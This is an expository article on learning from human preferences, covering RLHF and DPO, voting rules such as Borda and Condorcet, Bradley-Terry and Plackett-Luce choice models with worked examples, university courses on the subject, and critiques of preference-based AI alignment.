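# Learning from human preferences: where social choice, computational economics and machine learning meet

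## Comparisons, rankings and votes: the basic ideas

Learning from human preferences is a branch of machine learning in which engineers fit a system's objective to people's judgments about what is better, instead of writing the objective by hand. People give these judgments as comparisons between two options, rankings of several, or votes. The best-known use is in training chatbots. A company pays people to compare answers, then adjusts a language model to produce more of the kind they favoured. Because people disagree, engineers must also decide how to combine their judgments. Work on this problem goes back to the eighteenth century in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns many individual preferences into one decision. Psychologists, economists and statisticians supplied the models of how a single person chooses.

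### Why ask for comparisons

People can fairly easily say which of two answers is better, but it is very hard to state a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason developers moved from specifying good behaviour to learning it from human judgments.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed that comparisons can be enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody had an obvious formula for this task, and a person can't demonstrate it in the robot's body. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip came closer to the goal. The training took about an hour of human time. In their experiments with contractors, an average answer took three to five seconds.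 They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the answers were just as useful for learning.

Language-model developers adopted this recipe as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team produced a starting model by training GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so that nine ranked responses yielded 36 comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons. This is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for the responses people preferred.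 Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and the training adjusted the language model to increase its score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what the raters saw, and a language model that drifts far enough can produce bad responses that score well.

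*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. It is easier to run, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

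### One set of rankings, two winners

A rater, also called an annotator, labeler or voter, is a person who provides judgments. An option is one of the things raters compare, and a response is an option written by a language model. A pairwise comparison is a judgment that one of two options is better. A ranking orders several options from best to worst, so it implies a pairwise comparison between any two of them. A preference profile lists every rater's ranking of the same options, and an aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a single ranking, choice or lottery.

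Suppose 100 raters rank three responses to a question about mixing two medicines. Response A is an answer without a warning, B is an answer with a warning, and C is a refusal. Sixty raters rank them A, B, C, from best to worst. The other forty rank them B, C, A because they want the warning and prefer a refusal to an answer without one. The table shows how many raters prefer the response in each row to the response in each column.

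| Option | over A | over B | over C | Points | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60% |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 | 70% |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 | 20% |

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. In this example it is A, which beats both B and C by 60 to 40.

The points column uses the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda. Each rater gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. B gets 60 points from the larger group and 80 from the smaller, for a total of 140, against 120 for A and 40 for C. B therefore wins on points, although A is the majority's choice. The Borda score expresses an option's points as the rate at which raters prefer it to another option drawn at random. Since 40% of raters prefer B to A and all of them prefer B to C, B's Borda score is the average, 70%.

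Both counts are correct. Choosing A gives sixty people their favourite option and forty people their least favourite, while choosing B gives everyone their first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda's rule rewards broadly acceptable responses and penalises polarising ones, but they also report the classic complaint that it tends to favour bland ones. B's lead also depends on the presence of C, even though nobody ranks C first. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 under either method. Whether a third option should affect the choice between two others is the central issue in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

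A Condorcet winner doesn't always exist. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each option wins on this profile under a different standard voting rule. C wins under Borda's points. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts. B wins under ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities.

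Rankings also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Utility is a number for how good an option is for one person. It is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters, and cardinal if the gaps matter too. Suppose the sixty raters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the forty value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The total utility is 60 for A and 94 for B. Now suppose everyone's ranking stays the same, but the sixty value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the forty have only weak preferences and value B at 1, C at 0.95 and A at 0.9. The total is then 96 for A and 46 for B.

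Ratings carry cardinal information, but Stanford's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on the subject, notes that they bring calibration problems, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. Adding utilities across people also assumes that the units match, which no rating form can establish.

### Modelling, estimating, combining

Turning people's answers into a group decision involves three tasks that are easy to confuse. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, covers them in separate chapters.

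Modelling means stating how one person's answers relate to what that person wants. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a score and the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Estimation means finding those scores from a finite set of answers that contains errors. Combination means turning several people's preferences into one result, as with the hundred raters above.

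Modelling, estimation and combination are worth separating because they go wrong in different ways, and collecting more data reliably helps only with estimation. Stanford's *Aggregation*, the textbook's chapter on combining people's preferences, illustrates a modelling failure with a smart pantry that records its owner taking Doritos whenever they are available. If the designer assumed that people choose what they prefer, each further bag makes the system more confident that the owner wants Doritos, when the owner may prefer healthier food and be giving in to habit. In combination, if raters split 60 to 40 between A and B, choosing between the two is the same problem with a million raters as with a hundred.

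In RLHF, the developer does all three tasks in one step, by pooling everybody's comparisons and fitting one score per response. Where raters broadly agree, this is more or less estimation. Halpern and colleagues argue that where raters conflict, fitting the reward model also aggregates their preferences, using a rule that nobody chose. Under idealised conditions that rule is Borda's, so the fitted scores would rank B first on the medicine question.

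### Error or real difference

How much this matters depends on why raters disagree. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish two views of voting. In the first, some options are better than others regardless of how people vote, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which are better. In the second, people simply have different preferences, and voting is a way to find a compromise that does well for the group. The first view fits disagreement about whether a response states the correct dose, since that question has one right answer. The second fits disagreement about whether a bare answer is better than a refusal, which may well depend on who is reading.

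If voters disagree because some of them make mistakes, the task is to infer the truth that makes the observed votes most likely. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) traces this idea to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 imagined voters who each order any pair of options correctly with the same fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 0.6 and voters err independently. If A is truly better than B, the chance of our 60–40 split is proportional to 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰. If B is truly better, it is proportional to 0.4⁶⁰ × 0.6⁴⁰. The first number is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times the second. The combined votes therefore give near-certainty even though each voter is only a little more accurate than a coin flip, and more voters would increase that certainty. Under these assumptions, the majority's choice between two options is always the most likely truth, a standard result that *Lecture Notes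 on Voting Theory* (2021) offers as a justification of majority rule.

If raters disagree because their preferences really differ, that calculation doesn't apply, because there is no fact that the forty missed. Extra raters would only measure the split more precisely. The designer then needs a rule for settling conflicts, and reasons why the people who lose should accept it.

The two views also differ on how to treat dissenters. If votes are noisy measurements, it makes sense to identify unreliable raters and give their votes less weight. Statistical methods have long done this by checking how often each rater disagrees with the others. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that a method that equates consensus with correctness risks discarding a minority group's valid judgments along with careless ones.

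Even if we treat disagreement as error, the winner depends on what kind of error people make. Under Condorcet's assumption, the most likely true ranking of our three responses is A, B, C. Conitzer and Sandholm show that Borda's rule is also a maximum-likelihood rule, but for a different kind of noise, in which the probability of a vote doubles with each place that it moves the true winner up. With that noise, the same votes favour B over A by 2²⁰, about a million to one. Both accounts of human error sound plausible, but they give overwhelming confidence in opposite conclusions. The Bucklin rule, which picks the option that most quickly gathers a majority as one counts down the ballots, is not a maximum-likelihood rule under any noise model in which voters err independently and in the same way.

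Standard practice in RLHF follows the error view. Christiano and colleagues explicitly assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Conitzer and colleagues describe RLHF methods in general as assuming that raters' answers are noisy reflections of one true reward function. Ouyang and colleagues said their procedure had captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values.

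Agreement rates alone don't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. The contractors who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and *TaP* (2025) reports a figure near 80% for raters who judged 300 pairs of responses. Suppose every comparison had a right answer and each rater independently missed it 16% of the time. Two raters would then agree on about 73% of comparisons. Now suppose nobody made mistakes, but on every comparison 84% of people preferred one response and 16% preferred the other. Two raters picked at random would again agree about 73% of the time. Asking the same rater the same question twice would help, since a rater with a settled preference should repeat their answer, while one who makes random mistakes should sometimes change it.

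Public datasets rarely allow such checks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares how different pools of raters judge the same items, using MultiPref, where each of 10,461 comparisons has two judgments from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Two other well-known datasets were unsuitable for this comparison because no two people rate the same item in PRISM, and HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores, without identifying who gave which score.

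A rater may also have no preference and click on something because the form requires it, a case neither view covers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places answers on a scale from stable preferences, through weak ones partly created by how the question is asked, to responses that reflect no preference. A response of the last kind is not an estimate of the truth and gives the rater no claim on the outcome.

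These cases are still hard to tell apart. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference judgments reflect the variety of human values and that developers should keep them in the data, but it concedes that distinguishing them from mistakes remains a practical challenge. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) approached the problem by recording how raters read as they compared responses. It found that re-reading was associated with agreement, and longer paths that looped back and forth with disagreement. Some disagreement might therefore come from close calls and low confidence, but this correlation can't show which raters were unsure and which had different preferences.

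## How the subject came together: seminars, a course and a textbook

For a long time, voting theorists, economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers worked separately on methods for finding out what people want. Efforts to connect this work began with conference workshops in the early 2010s. Stanford has taught the subject as one course since 2023, and the course now has its own textbook. It is still debatable whether this is one field. Researchers share many models, but they publish in different places and accept different kinds of evidence, and some think preferences are the wrong starting point.

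### Workshops before chatbots

In 2011 the machine-learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, hosted a workshop on models of choice. According to VideoLectures' *Choice Models and Preference Learning*, the organisers were mainly worried about having too little data. A shop or search engine may have many users and items but know only a few of the users' preferences, so it has to infer the rest. The organisers hoped social networks would help, although they thought it was still hard to infer someone's preferences from their social connections. Their list of eight topics included combining rankings.

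A second NIPS workshop, in 2014, was about a lack of contact between disciplines. NeurIPS's *Analysis of Rank Data* describes three groups, each with its own tools for rankings: machine learning, operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics) and computational social choice, which studies voting rules as algorithms. All three dealt with long lists of options and rankings that were incomplete or full of errors, but there was "limited interaction between these areas". The organisers wanted a shared language. Their programme also contrasted social choice, where a group needs a single ranking, with recommendation, where each person can get their own.

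In March of the same year, 44 researchers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. In *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2014) report that the aim was to establish a common basis of understanding for a field "still in an early stage of its development". The whole first day was spent on tutorials in which each community explained its basics to the others.

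In one tutorial, Roman Słowiński argued that several disciplines face the same problem of comparing options along dimensions that conflict. In social choice a dimension is one voter's judgment, in multi-criteria decision aiding it is a criterion such as price or safety, and in decisions under risk it is the probability of an outcome. The only objective information is dominance, meaning that one option is at least as good as another on every dimension, and this leaves many pairs undecided. In the medicine example, all hundred raters prefer the answer with a warning (B) to the refusal (C), so B dominates C. Dominance doesn't determine how either compares with the bare answer (A), so someone has to supply further value judgments.

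The participants also compared how three of their disciplines work. Preference learning is the machine-learning branch of the subject. Multi-criteria decision aiding helps a decision maker weigh conflicting criteria. Conjoint analysis is a market-research method that estimates how much each product feature matters to consumers from their responses to hypothetical products. The table shows part of the comparison.

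| | Preference learning | Multi-criteria decision aiding | Conjoint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | A population's | One user's | A population's |
| View of the data | Noisy | Consistent, if necessary after correction | Noisy, but from a well-designed study |
| Assumptions | Possibly weak, with massive data to compensate | Stronger, with a basis in axioms | Interpretable, often linear models |
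| Test of success | Accuracy on data | User satisfaction, which is hard to measure | Business results |

Social choice had a place among the tutorials but no column in this comparison.

A talk by Nir Ailon, a computer scientist at the Technion in Haifa, showed how close the problems are mathematically. A system repeatedly puts n items in order. After each attempt it receives scores for how much that round's user wanted each item, and its penalty grows the further down the list the wanted items are. This describes both a search engine and a version of rank aggregation in which the inputs arrive one at a time. Ailon and his co-authors had an algorithm whose expected penalty exceeds that of the best fixed ranking by at most the order of n√L + n², where L is the best ranking's penalty. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the scores, so it doesn't depend on a theory of how people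 choose.

### Stanford's course

Stanford University launched CS329H, Machine Learning from Human Preferences, in autumn 2023 with the complaint that existing approaches were "largely reinvented independently in each subfield". Two examples support this complaint. The first is the condition that a fitted Bradley-Terry model must match each option's predicted average win rate to its actual one. Halpern and colleagues trace this condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. The second is the maximal lottery, a random choice among options that no other random choice beats by majority on average. Germain Kreweras introduced it and Peter Fishburn developed it, but others later found it independently and called it the "game theory method" in voting and the "von Neumann winner" in machine learning.

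The 2023 course covered the separate literatures together. One week's reading list included Duncan Luce's 1959 book on individual choice and econometric work by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train, with the new DPO paper as additional reading. Psychology and marketing researchers joined a discussion, and two guest lecturers covered how to design rules that reward truthful answers. No session had social choice in its title. In 2024 Stanford University added a lecture on social choice and game theory, followed two days later by a guest lecture from Tan Zhi Xuan, a critic of the preference-based approach.

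The autumn 2026 course began on 23 September and has 18 sessions. Apart from an introduction and a summary, Stanford divides them into five units:

- Foundation (three sessions) covers models of choice.
- Learning (six sessions) covers fitting those models, choosing which questions to ask, RLHF and DPO.
- Action (three sessions) covers systems that must make decisions while they are still learning what people want.
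- Inversion (two sessions) covers the gap between what people choose and what they want, including raters' taste for a particular writing style.
- Aggregation (two sessions, on 16 and 18 November) covers the impossibility theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, then fairness and the pooling of information.

The syllabus still describes the subject as "assembled from six fields that rarely talk", though it names only five: psychometrics, discrete choice, reinforcement learning, information retrieval and normative theory. A project counts for half of the grade. Students first submit a pre-analysis plan containing everything except the experiments, a practice familiar from experimental economics and psychology. They then write up the results in the format of a NeurIPS paper.

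In *Introduction*, a set of undated slides for the course, Koyejo gives a longer list of foundations, including marketing, human-computer interaction and ethics, and says the course leans towards breadth over depth. Koyejo also warns that human feedback favours length and an authoritative tone, and that labelling often depends on low-cost labour.

### The textbook

Truong, Haupt and Koyejo's textbook grew out of lecture notes from the 2023 and 2024 classes. Stanford's outline divides it into foundations, learning and society. Chapter 1 introduces models of choice and focuses on Luce's independence, the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Chapter 2 fits these models to data. Chapter 3 covers how to choose which comparisons to ask for, since answering them takes people's time. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer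 should narrow down the scores. Chapter 4 covers decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to recommend a known favourite or try something new to learn more.

Chapter 5 is about disagreement between people. It covers the impossibility theorems, some ways around them, and Community Notes, the system that attaches readers' notes to posts on X. Chapter 6, titled "Whose?", is about whose preferences should count, and chapter 7 lists open problems.

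One of the book's examples shows the value of a unified treatment. The Elo system for rating chess players is a standard machine-learning algorithm applied to the Bradley-Terry model. When a player wins a game that the model gave them probability p of winning, the algorithm makes that result more likely under the model by raising the player's score in proportion to the slope of log p, which is 1 − p, and Elo uses the same rule. A favourite with a 75% chance of winning therefore gains a quarter of the maximum step for a win, while an outsider with a 10% chance gains nine tenths of it.

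The history in the Stanford book is less reliable. The closing chapter says Bradley and Terry introduced their model for ranking chess players, but it was Zermelo who studied tournaments. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper was about incomplete block designs, which are experiments where each judge sees only some of the items.

Most of the recommended routes through the book skip chapters 5 and 6, which cover disagreement. The route for practitioners covers chapters 1, 2 and 4, economists who know discrete choice skim chapter 1 and study chapters 2 and 4, and machine-learning specialists read chapters 2 to 4. Only the route for readers interested in society and theory includes chapters 5 and 6. Stanford University's *Teaching Materials* has slides for the first six chapters but problem sets for only the first four. This is odd given Chapter 6's thesis, because a practitioner can learn to fit one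 score per response to everybody's pooled comparisons without reaching the chapter on how pooling affects people who disagree.

The thesis is that every technical choice in preference learning is also a choice about whose preferences matter. Stanford University's *Whose?* develops it with an imaginary AI assistant for peer review, at a conference with 10,000 papers and 5,000 reviewers. One reviewer is a senior professor with a light teaching load who writes 800 words per review. Another is a postdoc, who may be just as expert but works 60-hour weeks and writes 400 words at midnight. If the developers treat length as a sign of thoroughness, they will collect more data from the professor, and the assistant will learn the professor's style better. The professor then uses it more and generates more data, while the postdoc stops using it.

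The chapter calls this the inversion problem. Behaviour depends on what a person thinks and also on context, such as free time or fluency in English, so a system that ignores context will be wrong about people whose circumstances are unusual. One remedy is stratified sampling, in which the developers set a minimum amount of data for each group, but they then need more questions to reach the same overall accuracy.

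This mechanism is plausible, but the chapter doesn't measure how strong it is. The chapter's claim that a 10% sampling bias can become a 40% performance gap after one round of feedback is an illustration. "Every technical choice" is also too strong. If two algorithms find the same best-fitting scores and one is faster, choosing between them doesn't change whose preferences count. The argument is much stronger for the choices the chapter examines, which are whom to ask, what model to assume, how to weight people and when to overrule them.

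### Starting from voting

Stanford's students spend most of the term on how individuals choose before they reach groups. Northwestern University's *Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment*, a seminar taught by Professor Elkind and aimed at doctoral students, starts with groups, so students encounter conflict between raters from the outset. It covers how ideas from computational social choice can improve AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and RLHF in particular. Students present recent papers, mostly from the large machine-learning conferences since 2023, and try to extend them. The course description does not mention the psychology or econometrics of choice.

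The seminar's approach resembles the agenda that Conitzer and colleagues drew from a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They wrote that the necessary background came from "so far mostly disjoint communities" and organised their paper around decisions that developers were making without much discussion, including what exactly people are choosing between, who gives feedback and in what form. They proposed that feedback should be natural to give, informative and usable in training. Asking raters to sort responses alphabetically would be easy and usable but would reveal nothing about their values. Free-text comments would be informative, but developers couldn't yet train on them directly.

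Conitzer and colleagues mainly propose making aggregation an explicit step. Ordinary RLHF typically has one rater per prompt. Under their proposal, a jury would rank the same responses, and the developer would combine the rankings with a voting rule it has chosen openly, then train the reward model on the result. For the medicine question, the developer would have to choose between Borda's rule and majority comparisons before training. A jury of ten would also have to make ten times as many judgments per prompt as a single rater.

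In the second version, a model learns to predict each rater's scores from the rater's characteristics. The developer then simulates a representative population and combines its scores. This needs fewer people, but the result depends on whether the simulated people resemble real ones. The paper contains no experiments on either version and doesn't recommend a particular voting rule.

By June 2026 there were enough results for Halpern and colleagues to write a survey. It mostly covers the voting rule that standard training already applies and what can go wrong with it. It also identifies two ways in which alignment differs from an election. First, an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model has to score responses, prompts and users that nobody sampled. Second, people interact with the trained language model, not the reward model, and a reward model with good formal properties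 may still produce a language model that lacks them. The survey has no section on raters who misreport their preferences or on how to choose raters, which was one of the first questions Conitzer and colleagues raised.

### Proof and measurement

In a different programme, researchers learn the aggregation rule itself from data. They write an auction or voting rule as a neural network and adjust it by gradient descent, the method that trains language models. An and Du (2026) review this work in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* and list 18 open problems across auctions, group decisions and AI alignment. Several concern whether anyone can verify what such a rule does.

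Some requirements can be built into the network's design. For example, if swapping two bidders' inputs always swaps their outputs, the auction is guaranteed to treat bidders alike. Strategyproofness, the requirement that nobody gains by misreporting, is harder to guarantee because it covers every possible lie. A common method searches for the most profitable lie during training and penalises the network for the gain. If the search misses the best lie, the measured gain is too small, and an auction that seemed safe in training may be open to manipulation.

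The disciplines also differ on what counts as evidence that a rule is good. In the medicine example, 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B, so a model that always predicts A will be right 60% of the time. By the accuracy test in the Dagstuhl comparison, no model can do better on this pair without information about individual raters. But the model's accuracy doesn't tell a social choice theorist which response to give. The theorist wants to know whether a rule meets some requirement for every possible preference profile, so a single invented counterexample shows that it fails. An engineer can reasonably ask how often such a profile occurs in practice. An and Du think universal guarantees can rule out rules that do well on realistic data, but they also warn that rules tuned to data can fail when conditions change.

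Publication habits still reflect these differences, although less than they used to. The 2011 organisers pointed to conferences on web search and data mining. The Dagstuhl group planned a special issue of an operations research journal in which the communities would all analyse one industrial dataset. Conitzer and colleagues published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and Halpern and colleagues in *SIGecom Exchanges*, which serves researchers in economics and computation. The communities share models and have a history of rediscovering them, so I would call this one problem with a shared toolkit. I hesitate to call it one field while its members disagree about what counts as a good result.

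### The case against preferences

All of this work assumes that preferences are the right thing to learn. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which they describe as a broad critical review rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis.

Their first objection is about inferring preferences from behaviour. A common model makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 choices are random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. But real mistakes are often systematic. For example, people react to how a question is framed, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Letting the system learn people's biases along with their preferences doesn't solve the problem by itself. Someone who always picks tea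 over coffee might like tea and choose well, or might like coffee and reliably choose badly. The behaviour is the same either way, and they cite a result that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out the absurd second one.

They also doubt that a single number can represent what a person values. A utility function implies that any two options are comparable, but someone may find that honesty and kindness conflict and have no common scale for weighing them. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preference does not learn why the person holds it. They add that when several people are involved, developers often ask raters a narrow question, such as which response is less harmful, and treat the answer as an overall preference.

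Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles instead of preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. A standard for medical assistants might require a warning about mixing medicines even though sixty of our hundred raters would rather not see one. Different systems could follow different standards, so nobody would have to combine all of humanity's preferences into one objective.

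The social choice papers already contain part of a reply. Some developers train models on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves aggregation to the level of principles, because someone must combine people's views about the principles and decide what happens when principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues make a similar point about who gets a say in writing the principles. Standards for social roles raise the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want agreement instead of a vote, but negotiations can fail, and then the group needs another way to decide.

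This reply doesn't answer the objections about individual people. If a single score misrepresents what each rater values, a better voting rule will combine the same misrepresentations. Researchers in the field have conceded some of this. The Stanford textbook accepts that preferences depend on context and can be manipulated, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's biased answers correspond to anything real. They also suggest a compromise in which raters justify their rankings by citing principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to score responses on each principle separately and then to weigh the principles against each other. That would preserve some of the reasons behind a judgment, although the last step would still produce a single number.

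## Statistical models of choice

Most statistical models of choice assume that a single number can represent what a person values, and add randomness to explain why people choose inconsistently. In a random utility model, a person's utility for an option is a fixed score plus a random error, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the person usually chooses A, but chooses B whenever B's error exceeds A's by more than 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a single number can represent what a person values.

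The error might be a lapse of attention, a passing mood, or a quality of the option that the researcher didn't record, and these can look the same in the data.

### Two kinds of noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927. He was researching food preferences in the 1920s, according to Stanford's *Human Preference Models*. The errors in his model follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The difference between two normal errors is also normal, so the chance that A beats B is the share of a bell curve that lies below the gap between their scores.

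The Bradley-Terry model comes from a different error distribution, the Gumbel, which has a longer tail on the high side. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents the two as versions of one model that differ only in their noise. To derive the formula, give each option a strength w, equal to exp(score). An option's total then stays below any level x with probability exp(−w·e⁻ˣ). If the errors are independent, the totals of A and B both stay below x with probability exp(−(w_A + w_B)·e⁻ˣ). The higher of the two totals therefore has a Gumbel distribution too, with the strengths added together. Whatever the level of that higher total, the chance that it belongs to A is

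w_A / (w_A + w_B).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one option beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so an option that scores 1 higher than another beats it 73% of the time. With three or more options, the probability of choosing one is its strength (the exponential of its score) divided by the sum of all their strengths.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen justifications for the model. One of them, which Thompson and Singh gave in 1967, explains why people's errors might follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If its intensity is the average of the stimuli, it is approximately normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If its intensity is that of the strongest stimulus, it approximately follows a Gumbel distribution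 for most common kinds of stimuli. This explanation seems hard to test on someone comparing two chatbot responses.

The choice between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models makes little practical difference. Suppose both give A a 75% chance of beating B. If we double the gap between their scores, the chance becomes 90.0% under Bradley-Terry and 91.1% under Thurstone. If we triple it, the chances are 96.4% and 97.8%. It would take many comparisons between items with very different scores to tell the models apart, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted results are usually very similar.

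The formula arose in Zermelo's work on chess tournaments and in Bradley and Terry's on experimental designs. Duncan Luce derived it again in 1959 from an assumption about how choices change when the set of options changes. Daniel McFadden connected it to random utility in economics in 1974, and his work on discrete choice won him a Nobel prize in 2000.

Adding 5 to every score changes none of the model's predictions, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful. A gap measures how consistently people choose one option over the other, which isn't necessarily how strongly they prefer it. If everyone slightly prefers tea to coffee and always chooses tea, the model's best estimate of the gap is infinite.

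### From pairs to full rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings. A rater picks a first choice from all the options, with probabilities proportional to their strengths, then repeats this with the remaining options. With strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, the chance of the ranking A, B, C is 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%. The chances of all the rankings that place A above B add up to two thirds, the same as Bradley-Terry's 6/(6 + 3). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit John Yellott with linking the model to random utility. If each option's error is an independent Gumbel draw, ranking the options by total utility produces these probabilities.

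Many developers split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did when it turned nine ranked responses into 36 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, since a rater who mistakenly ranks the worst response first gets eight of them wrong. Fang and colleagues note that treating the pairs as independent still gives a usable estimator, even though the assumption is wrong. But 36 such comparisons carry less information than 36 collected separately.

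### Fitting the scores

The standard way to estimate the scores is maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. Suppose there are three chess players, X, Y and Z, and each pair plays ten games with no draws. The table shows their results and the win rates under the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model.

| Pairing | Result | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
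|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 7–3 | 70% | 57% |
| Y against Z | 8–2 | 80% | 67% |
| X against Z | 6–4 | 60% | 73% |

X has 13 wins in total, Y has 11 and Z has 6. At the maximum of the likelihood, every player's expected number of wins equals the actual number. The fitted rates give X 5.7 expected wins against Y and 7.3 against Z, which add up to 13.

Zermelo also gave a procedure for finding this fit, which starts every player at a strength of 1. For each player, it divides the number of games against each opponent by the sum of the two players' strengths, then adds up the results. The player's new strength is their number of wins divided by this total. X's first update is 13 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.3, and the same calculation gives 1.1 for Y and 0.6 for Z. The second round gives 1.38, 1.09 and 0.54. Further rounds converge to strengths in the ratio 2.70 to 2.03 to 1. The procedure always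 reaches the best fit, but it can be slow. Newman published a faster version in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) compares the two as members of one family.

None of the fitted rates matches its observed rate. There are three observed rates but only two score gaps to adjust, so a perfect match would be a coincidence. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 free scores. Having so few scores lets the model predict pairs that nobody has compared, but much of the data doesn't affect the fit. If the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fit depends only on each player's total wins. If X had beaten Y 6–4, Y had beaten Z 7–3 and X had beaten Z 7–3, the totals and therefore the scores would be the same, even though the model describes those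 results much better.

Sometimes there is no finite solution. If X had won all 20 games, raising X's score would always make the results more probable, so the estimate would grow without limit. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when every way of dividing the options into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. The medicine example meets this condition. C's score stays finite even though no rater prefers the refusal (C) to the answer with a warning (B), because forty prefer C to the bare answer (A) and sixty prefer A to B.

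RLHF data would usually fail Ford's test if every response had its own score, because the response that a rater ranks first never loses. For models with a separate score per option, researchers usually penalize large scores or use a Bayesian prior, which has much the same effect. A reward model instead uses all the comparisons to fit one shared function of the prompt and the response. Researchers can add other influences to a model in the same way, such as home advantage in sport or an item's position in a list of search results.

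The Elo system from the Stanford textbook's example fits the same likelihood one game at a time. After each game, the winner's rating rises by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. At the best fit, a player's actual wins equal their expected wins, so the changes from all their games would cancel out. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a player who is 200 points ahead should win 76% of games. With a step size of 20, that player gains 4.8 points for a win, and the opponent gains 15.2 for an upset.

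Elo's update steps don't shrink, so its ratings never settle and depend on the order of the games. This is useful when players improve or decline, but when the options don't change, a full maximum-likelihood fit is better. Operators of chatbot leaderboards face the same choice when they rank language models.

### When a third option changes the odds

The lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* express Luce's independence as an equality of odds, in which the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b is the same for the set {a, b} as for {a, b, c}. Any model in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its fixed strength satisfies this, and Luce proved the converse. Arrow's independence is a separate requirement on how a group's ranking depends on its members' rankings.

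In a well-known counterexample to Luce's independence, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so they should be equally likely to take either bus. Luce's independence keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, so all three options must have a probability of one third, and the car's share falls from a half. A more believable prediction is that the car keeps its half and the buses get a quarter each.

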